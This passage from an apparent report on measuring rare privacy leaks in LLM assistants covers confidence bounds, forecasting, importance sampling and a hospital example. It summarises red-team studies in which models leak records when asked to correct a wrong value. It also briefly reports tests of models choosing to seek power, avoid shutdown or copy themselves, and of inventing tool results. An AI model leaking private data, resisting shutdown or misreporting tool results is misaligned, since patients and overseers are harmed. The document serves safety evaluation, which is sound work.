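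Repeated sampling is still the right method for a claim about one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses exact confidence limits to bound the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. If the developer asks for a neighbour's blood results 10,000 times in identical words, and the assistant refuses every time, the probability that this prompt elicits the results is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that prompt. To estimate the leak rate across all conversations, the developer learns more from one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts than from ten answers to each of 1,000.

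Asking a judge model to check each answer several times adds little, because a judge that misses a paraphrased diagnosis once will probably miss it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123.

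### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

The developer might remove chance by setting the temperature to 0, which can reduce leaks. The assistant that refuses to reveal the neighbour's results 999 times in 1,000 would probably refuse every time. However, the hospital would have to keep the same setting after launch. If it tested at temperature 0 and launched at temperature 1, the one-in-a-thousand leak would return, and the test would have been very unlikely to detect it.

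The limit of 3/n still holds if the hospital uses temperature 0 throughout. If answers are perfectly repeatable, each prompt leaks either always or never. The leak rate is then the probability that a real conversation contains a prompt that leaks, and n clean conversations bound it at 3/n as before. The only difference is that the developer learns nothing by repeating a prompt, because the answer will be the same.

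Slightly rewording a prompt can change the model's answer. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measured the effect on accuracy by finding the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Across five wordings of the instruction, that size ranged from 26 to 43 for a model with 14 billion weights, but only from 21 to 22 for a model half as large from the same family. The paper recommends testing several wordings and relying on the lowest result. The hospital's input would vary even if the wording were fixed, because it includes patient records that change from day to day.

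Even at temperature 0, answers vary with server load. *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports that researchers at Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and received 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens before diverging. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolated the effect of batching by running one prompt at temperature 0 alone and in four kinds of batch. The answer changed in only one of the four, a batch of eight, where it differed from the 58th token onwards. The experiment therefore shows that batching can alter an answer, but not how often it does.

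*The Instability of Safety* compared five answers per prompt at temperature 0. All five were identical for 73% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the apparent changes between refusing and complying came from the judge model that labelled the answers. Qwen's decision seemed to change on 81 prompts, but on at least nine of them the judge model had given different labels to identical texts.

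Engineers can remove most of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the differences. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Thinking Machines has released code that makes a Qwen model's answers repeatable. Repeatable answers let hospital staff reproduce a leak and investigate it, but they don't show how the assistant would answer a prompt that nobody has tried.

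### When testers can declare a capability absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold p₀ in advance and assumes that the model's true success rate is at least p₀. If the model succeeds too rarely for that assumption to be plausible, the tester rejects it and concludes that the rate is below p₀. If the model never succeeds, the tester needs about 3/p₀ trials to reach this conclusion, which is the rule of three solved for the number of trials.

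Suppose the hospital's policy requires a leak rate below one in 10,000. The developer needs about 30,000 clean conversations to support that claim, so even a perfect result on 10,000 is not enough. A test of 30,000 conversations that allows no leaks can also fail assistants that meet the requirement. An assistant that leaks once in 20,000 conversations has only a 22% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test.

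Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test that can stop early. After each trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio between an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, and stops once the ratio strongly favours one of them. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. For example, a developer may want to distinguish an assistant that leaks once in 100,000 conversations from one that leaks once in 10,000, with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction. A fixed-size test needs about 63,000 conversations and passes an assistant that leaks at most twice. A sequential test can stop after about 33,000 if all are clean, and averages about 40,000 for the better assistant.

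These guarantees require the developer to fix the stopping rule in advance. Repeating a failed test until it passes can make a bad assistant look good. An assistant that leaks in 3 of every 10,000 conversations on average has a 5% chance of passing a test of 10,000 conversations, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. If the developer changes the assistant between attempts, the changes may help, but they may also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures afterwards, so each change largely restarts the count of clean conversations.

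Making more claims also requires more tests. The hospital may want a separate assurance for each of 20 kinds of data, such as diagnoses, addresses and appointment times. At 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one clean result is misleading could be as high as 64% if the errors are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi address this with the Bonferroni and Simes corrections. Bonferroni divides the 5% error allowance by the number of claims, which for 20 claims raises the limit from 3/n to about 6/n. Simes is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the results are related. For both, n counts only the tests relevant to each claim. If 500 of the 10,000 conversations could have revealed a diagnosis, the Bonferroni limit for diagnoses is 6/500, or 1.2% of such conversations.

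Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability had used too few tests for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. Kaur audited eight safety test suites and found a similar shortage. A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular suite, and a 12% chance on the largest suite, which has 2,100. Kaur adds that showing a new version is better than the old one takes even more tests. About 300 prompts without a harmful output are enough to bound the harm rate below 1%, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version.

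### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers met the same problem decades earlier in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Aviation rules called for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

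Fixing faults as testing finds them does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli analysed data from an experiment in which programmers removed a program's faults one by one. The failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Leaks are likely to follow the same pattern, with common ones appearing early in testing and rare ones remaining.

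Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, the hospital can run many test conversations in parallel and does not have to wait for them to occur in real time. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception. If a system receives one input a month and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, engineers could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days. Three million test conversations are therefore expensive but possible. It is harder to make them independent and realistic, and to judge every answer correctly.

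IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related electronic systems, reflects these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics would not solve the problem, because the evidence was too scarce. One alternative they describe is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests. Plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms. A hospital that followed this example would limit the data its assistant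 can reach and plan for occasional leaks of that data.

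## Estimating leaks too rare to appear in a test

When a language model gives a clean answer in a test, its token probabilities show how close it came to leaking. Engineers testing a flight computer don't have this information, because each run shows only whether the computer failed. Several research groups have used token probabilities to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Their work is the best reply to the argument that rare leaks can't be detected until they happen.

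### How risk adds up across prompts

If users send n prompts whose elicitation probabilities (the chance of a leak in one sampled answer) are p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance that at least one answer leaks is

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A single prompt can account for almost all of this risk. Suppose that 999,999 of the hospital's million monthly conversations each have an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the remaining one has a probability of 0.5. The 999,999 conversations together carry a 0.1% risk of a leak, and the remaining one raises the total to just over 50%. A test of 10,000 conversations drawn at random from that million has a 1% chance of including the high-risk conversation, and even if it does, there is a 50% chance that the assistant won't leak anything in the test.

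The aggregate risk is again about 50% if there is no bad prompt but every one of the million conversations has an elicitation probability of seven in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that risk often comes mostly from the worst few prompts, but that it can also be high when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

Measuring a low elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes thousands of answers. If the unwanted output is one particular sentence, the developer can calculate its probability with a single pass through the model. The developer adds the sentence after the prompt, reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens in turn, and multiplies them. If the sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.5, the model will open its answer with that sentence once in 10,000 times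 on average.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be once there are many more prompts than in the test. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts from the distribution expected in use, and measure each prompt's elicitation probability p.
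2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the prompts by score. The tenth-highest of 1,000 marks the top 1%, and the highest marks the top 0.1%.
4. For the ten highest prompts, plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the point where the fraction is 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n prompts, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

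The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the hospital finds that the threshold is 10⁻⁹ for the top 1% of its test prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the top 0.1%. The exponent has gone from −9 to −6, a division by 1.5, and the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt leaks when asked once |
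|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

In this example, almost certainly none of the 1,000 test answers would contain a leak. The developer would still learn that a month's traffic is likely to include a prompt that makes the model leak sensitive data once in 60 attempts.

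Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. The largest values of many kinds of random quantities follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with regularities in how language models improve during training, and then checked how well it fitted.

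The main check in "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 model-written prompts for each. It measured how likely four Claude models were to reply to each prompt with a particular harmful sentence. The paper then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts of misuse among 90,000 prompts from a test set of 900, the figure was 86%. The paper also forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

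The forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous for the hospital than overestimates because they make the assistant look safer than it is.

Some of the errors were probably very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little absolute difference, but a developer can't count on the probabilities being that small.

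A second experiment used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of developer instructions to test whether the model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, they were off by 0.14.

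Neither experiment involved private data. To use the method for leaks, the hospital would have to assume that its test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues did, and that leak probabilities follow the same kind of line. It would also need to measure paraphrases and hints, which the probability of a single wording such as "He is HIV positive" leaves out.

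Jones and colleagues also tried a broader measure. They sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in each answer. In 75% of cases, their forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. But testing 10,000 prompts this way would take at least a million answers, and a keyword is a crude way to detect whether an answer reveals a diagnosis.

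### Sampling from a model altered to leak

Direct sampling becomes impractical for very low probabilities. To estimate a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p, a tester needs about 100/p samples, or 100 million for a leak that occurs once in a million answers. Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester samples from an altered model that leaks often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

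Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the detector judges x to be a leak and 0 if not. After drawing k answers x₁ … xₖ from the altered model, the tester calculates

estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

The ratio P/Q is the answer's weight. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts for a thousandth.

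Suppose a user asks the hospital assistant about a neighbour, and the assistant can respond in only three ways.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 100 samples | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not counted | 50 | 0 |
| Names the diagnosis | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.009 |
| Lists his HIV medicines | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 20 | 0.001 |

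The weights add up to 0.010, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's true leak probability. With 100 samples from the original model, the tester would have had a 1% chance of seeing a leak. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every leak that the original can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to 313 harmful requests and five open models. They altered each model with activation steering, which meant finding the difference between its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding that difference as it wrote. They kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples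 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

A test that takes one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request.

For much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered model by changing its weights. Training rewards the model for getting closer to the event and penalises it for moving too far from the original. It needs no examples of the event, so it can be used when nobody has ever seen one. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights. Most of their events were simple, such as a certain token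 appearing among the next 10 to 50 tokens, because they could work out the true probability of such events independently, even at one in a billion.

On GPT-2, the method used 128 samples after training to estimate the probabilities of events rarer than one in ten million. On average across these events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, direct sampling took over 800 times as much computing as the method, including the computing used for training.

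The method saved much less computing for events that could happen in several ways. When three words had to appear in any order, it reduced computing by at most a factor of 11. A model can leak a diagnosis in many wordings, so such a leak probably resembles these harder cases. For common events, the method wasn't worth using, because training took far more computing than simply sampling.

Both studies hold the prompt fixed, so their methods could estimate how likely one particular request for a neighbour's results is to succeed, but without the guarantee discussed in "What can be proved about a model's outputs". The altered model could be the version of the assistant that the developer built to leak as a check on the red team. But the developer would need access to both models' token probabilities, and to the weights of any model it steers or retrains. A hospital that rents its model from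 a supplier may not have access to either.

### Splitting a rare leak into likelier steps

Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Suppose the assistant retrieves the wrong patient's record in one conversation in 100, quotes from it in one in 50 of those, and reveals a diagnosis in one in 20 of those. The probability of this leak is

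1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000.

A few thousand conversations at each stage would give a reasonable estimate of each factor, whereas direct sampling would need millions to estimate the product. The calculation covers only leaks that pass through all the stages, so it would miss a diagnosis that the assistant reproduced from training data without retrieving any record.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a splitting tool that varies the prompt. It uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts of about 40 tokens, and requires only the target model's answers. The researchers studied two kinds of runaway output, extremely long answers and extreme repetition.

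In one run they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to such prompts. They began with 1,000 random prompts, of which the top tenth produced answers of at least 878 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 samples again. The top tenth of this group reached 1,719 tokens, and the top tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

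0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 calls to the model, a number that would produce only about one such answer by direct sampling. In the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling, the average estimates agreed within the margin of error. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

The hospital could try the same approach with a score for how much an answer reveals about a patient, but the score would have to rise gradually. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, there is no top tenth to keep, and the scores can't guide the search.

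*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does the splitting while the model is writing. It starts many answers to the same prompt, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how they seem to be developing. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones. Each answer carries a weight, and copies share the weight of their group. For example, if an unfinished answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies of 0.001 each and three of them end in a leak, they add 0.003 to the estimate. All the text comes from the original model, so testers don't need to build an altered one.

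A small story-writing model had about a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic story after one prompt, based on a million direct samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the better versions of the method averaged within 5% of that figure over 40 runs, while a version of Angell and colleagues' method overestimated it by 35%. But individual runs varied by more than the probability itself, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When Liu and colleagues grouped unfinished answers by the toxicity detector's score alone, the method was less efficient than direct sampling, because the opening words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end.

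| Method | What varies | Behaviour studied | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the top ten | Prompts and answers | Dangerous instructions, power-seeking and similar choices | Token probabilities, or many samples |
| Activation steering | Answers to a fixed prompt | Harmful compliance, flattery, invented facts | Weights |
| Iterative unalignment | Answers to a fixed prompt | Chosen words, profanity | Weights |
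| Weighted ensembles | Answers to a fixed prompt | Toxic stories, harmful compliance | Internal states |
| RareTrap | Prompts | Overlong or repetitive answers | Answers only |

None of these studies measured leaks of private data.

### Where the estimates can fail

An estimate for one prompt may be far off for a nearly identical one. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get round the refusals. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst rewording. They then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This suggests that estimates for many individual prompts can support a claim about the distribution those prompts come from.

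The choice of prompt distribution can matter as much as the choice of model. In the RareTrap study, one Nvidia model replied with more than 20,000 tokens to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The hospital could instead start from real conversations, as OpenAI does in the replay method described in "Whether tests resemble real use". The estimate would still not cover people who adapt their prompts to the assistant's replies.

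Every method's estimate is also distorted by the leaks its detector misses and the harmless answers it wrongly flags. These false alarms matter more as leaks get rarer. If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers and the true leak rate is one in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real leak.

If the definition of a leak changes, estimates that reuse earlier samples can be wrong. Liu and colleagues set up several methods to estimate how often stories met one definition of toxicity, then reused the samples for a looser definition. The two methods that sample from an altered distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The weighted ensembles' estimates were mostly within a few percent. A hospital that first counted only named diagnoses as leaks and later included hints would face the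 same problem. If it had sampled from an altered model, it would have to sample again.

Forecasting can also fail because the tail may not be regular. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual record number that makes the search tool return the wrong patient, and the assistant then always reveals that patient's data. This fault would cause about 20 leaks a month, but a test set of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including such a prompt. If it includes none, the fault doesn't affect the ten highest elicitation probabilities or the line extrapolated from them, so the forecast misses these leaks. The 3/n limit from a clean run is much looser but needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, so a developer who reports a forecast should report that limit as well.

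Importance sampling is unreliable when the altered model rarely produces some of the original's leaks. In the example of the neighbour, suppose the altered model still lists the medicines 20% of the time but names the diagnosis only once in 1,000 answers, and that naming the diagnosis accounts for 90% of the true risk. A run of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no answer that names the diagnosis, and the estimate is then about one in 100,000, ten times too low. If one such answer does appear, its weight is 0.09 and the estimate is about nine times too high. Over many runs the estimates still average to the true risk, but the developer will probably do only one run.

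If the altered model can't produce that answer at all, the estimate is too low in every run. The samples would not reveal the error, because the weights the tester sees would all look stable. Yang and colleagues warn that their checks on the weights cannot confirm that the altered model can reach the event by routes it has never taken.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how such estimates err. It estimates how often, across varying inputs, a given token would be the one a model rated most likely to come next. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, so it was feasible to run them on more than four billion random inputs and establish true probabilities as low as one in a billion.

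Two methods that used importance sampling to search for inputs often found none that triggered the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero. A third method recombined parts of the model's internal states as if they were independent. It never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. They traced some of its worst underestimates to a mistaken assumption about how often extreme internal states occur.

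The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the splitting method performed best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimated performed best. Some common scores can wrongly favour underestimates. In the work on iterative unalignment, the method scored best by relative mean squared error on an event whose probability it consistently underestimated, because an underestimate can add at most 1 to that score, however far off it is.

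A hospital deciding whether to launch has reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate the leak rate, because the extra work this causes is less harmful than the leaked records that result from an underestimate. It also has reason to treat an estimate of zero as a failed search.

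## Whether tests resemble real use

The limits and forecasts in the last two sections apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. If people use the hospital assistant in ways the developer didn't test, it may leak far more often than the test suggests, and the developer can't discover this by applying better statistics to the same test conversations.

### Coverage

A test's coverage is how much of the range of possible inputs and conditions it represents. The fraction of possible inputs tested is not a useful measure of coverage, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so 10,000 tests and 10 billion tests would both cover practically none of them.

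The share of possible prompts tested is the wrong measure, because most possible prompts are strings of nonsense that nobody will type, and many of the sensible ones differ in ways that don't affect the answer. The 3/n limit depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible inputs, much as an opinion poll's accuracy hardly depends on the size of the country. Tests go wrong when they leave out a condition under which the model behaves differently, as a poll does when it leaves out a group that votes differently. For the hospital assistant, such conditions could include the user's language, the length of the conversation, the documents in it, the tools the assistant calls, the type of data at stake and the model version.

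If a share w of conversations has a leak rate of u₁ and the rest have a leak rate of u₂, then

overall leak rate = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂.

Suppose 2% of the hospital's conversations include an uploaded document, but none of the developer's 10,000 test conversations did. Finding no leaks in those tests limits u₂, the leak rate without documents, to 3 in 10,000, but gives no information about u₁, the leak rate with documents. If the assistant leaks in one out of ten conversations with documents, those conversations alone will produce 2,000 leaks a month, when the developer expected at most 300 in total. A further 300 tests with documents and no leaks would limit u₁ to 1%, or 200 leaks a month.

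The developer can't test every combination of conditions. Five languages, four conversation lengths, five kinds of document, six tools and twenty kinds of data make 12,000 combinations, more than the number of test conversations. The developer has to judge which conditions matter, and experiments suggest that this is hard.

### Conditions that change the leak rate

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) measured the effect of several such conditions, mainly on Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model. "Sovereign" means roughly that a country can run the model without depending on foreign companies. The study also covered ten models from five other families.

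Each test placed three invented records in the model's instructions: one belonging to the logged-in user, one to the person the user asked about, and one to a bystander. A rule required the model to give personal data only to the person concerned. The 90 scenarios combined five settings, including a hospital's patient portal, with three languages for the rule (German, French and Italian) and six for the user's messages.

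In the simplest test, the user asked directly for the other person's social security number and diagnosis. In another, the user stated a wrong number or diagnosis and asked the model to correct it. A third test used the same request but a stricter rule that explicitly forbade such corrections.

| Model | Leaked on a direct request | Leaked by correcting a wrong value | Same, with the stricter rule |
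|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26% | 96% | 93% |
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested Qwen3 32B with the 90 direct requests would have found no leaks and could have concluded, using the rule of three, that its leak rate was below 3.3%. That limit is sound for direct requests, but the leak rate for requests for a correction was about 20 times the limit. Asking for a correction takes no technical skill, and a patient's relative could do it innocently while filling in a form.

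Leak rates also varied widely and unpredictably with the language of the rule. Apertus 8B leaked on 23 of the 90 direct requests, and 18 of those leaks came from the 30 scenarios with the Italian rule. A hospital that tested only in German and French would have measured a leak rate of 8%, compared with 60% in Italian. Otroshi Shahreza suspected the wording and tried two other versions of the Italian rule, but the model still leaked on 60% and 47% of requests. The Italian scenarios also had their own service descriptions, record labels and invented people, so the cause is still unknown.

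Other models had different weak points. Requests for corrections worked on Llama 3.1 8B 1% of the time under the French rule, but 39% to 40% of the time under the German and Italian ones. Several models leaked less when the requests were in Romansh, the least widely spoken of Switzerland's national languages, although earlier research had found that less common languages make it easier to get round a model's safety training. Qwen3 8B gave the correct value in 53% of cases in Romansh and in 82% to 100% in the other languages, perhaps because it was less capable in Romansh.

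A model can protect one type of data and leak another. Gemma 4 31B never leaked data by correcting a wrong value, and its answers to yes-or-no questions about a person's diagnosis were no more accurate than guessing. But its answers about whether that person was born before the user were right 96% of the time.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator can switch this on or off. When a user asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning off refused for 12% of people who had one and 10% of those who didn't. With reasoning on, it refused for 75% and 25%, so a refusal was itself a clue. Sensitive data can also appear in the reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B almost never leaked in its final answers, but its reasoning repeated protected details in 49% of complete replies. That is a leak if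 the hospital's interface displays the reasoning or stores it where unauthorised people can read it.

Updating a model can reduce one kind of leak and leave another almost unchanged. The last training stage of Apertus 70B cut leaks on direct requests from 32% to 4%, while leaks through corrections went from 96% to 95%. A developer who retested the model only with direct requests after this update would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

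A separate part of the study, on stereotypes, used 896 pairs of questions, but they were all variations on 17 items. Answers to versions of the same item were so similar that the 896 pairs were equivalent to only about 60 independent ones. In the leak tests, by contrast, the 270 requests for corrections were equivalent to about 247 independent ones, because the requests within each scenario differed in wording and usually concerned different people. Their coverage was still limited, because all 270 used the same rule in three languages. They cannot show how a model would behave under a rule that a hospital wrote for itself.

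### Canaries

A hospital that trains a model on case notes needs to know whether the model has memorised them. It can't try every prompt for every patient, so it may add canaries, which are fake records containing known secrets, to the training data. After training, testers try to make the model produce the secrets. They know exactly what the canaries contained and how often each appeared in the training data, which they rarely know for real records.

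It is difficult to draw conclusions about the real records from canaries. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, varied the design of canaries to see how much the results changed. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Each canary added an invented customer name and a four-digit code to a question, and the model learned to repeat both in its answer.

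To measure memorisation, they removed the code from the question and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank r, its exposure is

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(r).

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, the maximum. A model that has learned nothing typically ranks the true code near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1.

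The result depended heavily on whether the question had also contained the code during training. When it had, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after each canary had appeared 64 times, but when the code was left out of the question, it reached the maximum after 16 appearances. A model trained with the code in the question could copy it from there, so it did not have to learn which code belonged to which customer.

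Suppose a hospital trains a model to summarise case notes. The diagnosis is in both the note and the summary, so the model can learn to copy it. If the hospital instead trains a model to write letters from notes that omit the diagnosis, the model has to supply the diagnosis itself. Canaries whose sensitive details appear in both the input and the output could therefore show almost no memorisation, even while the model was memorising real records whose details appear only in the output.

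Timing also had a large effect, and its direction depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training example changes the weights. The table gives median exposure for canaries that appeared eight times.

| Learning rate | Canaries in the first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling during training | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

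A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the number of appearances varied between canaries. A tester who plants a few heavily repeated canaries as a check may therefore raise the exposure readings for all the others.

Recovering a canary proves that the training process can store a secret of that kind and that someone can extract it, but not how many real records are at risk. Failing to recover one proves less, because another prompt might succeed and real records may differ from the canary. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their measurements do not establish how great the risk is for real private records. They recommend that auditors test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and check whether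 their conclusions still hold when the timing and the other canaries change.

### Replaying real conversations

Instead of guessing which conditions matter, a developer can take test inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a new model:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations that users had with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
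2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. This is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The random sample includes languages, topics and conversation lengths in roughly the same proportions as real use, so the developer doesn't have to think of each condition in advance.

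Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven categories concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. None of the 20 covered the disclosure of sensitive data, so the study is only indirect evidence about leaks.

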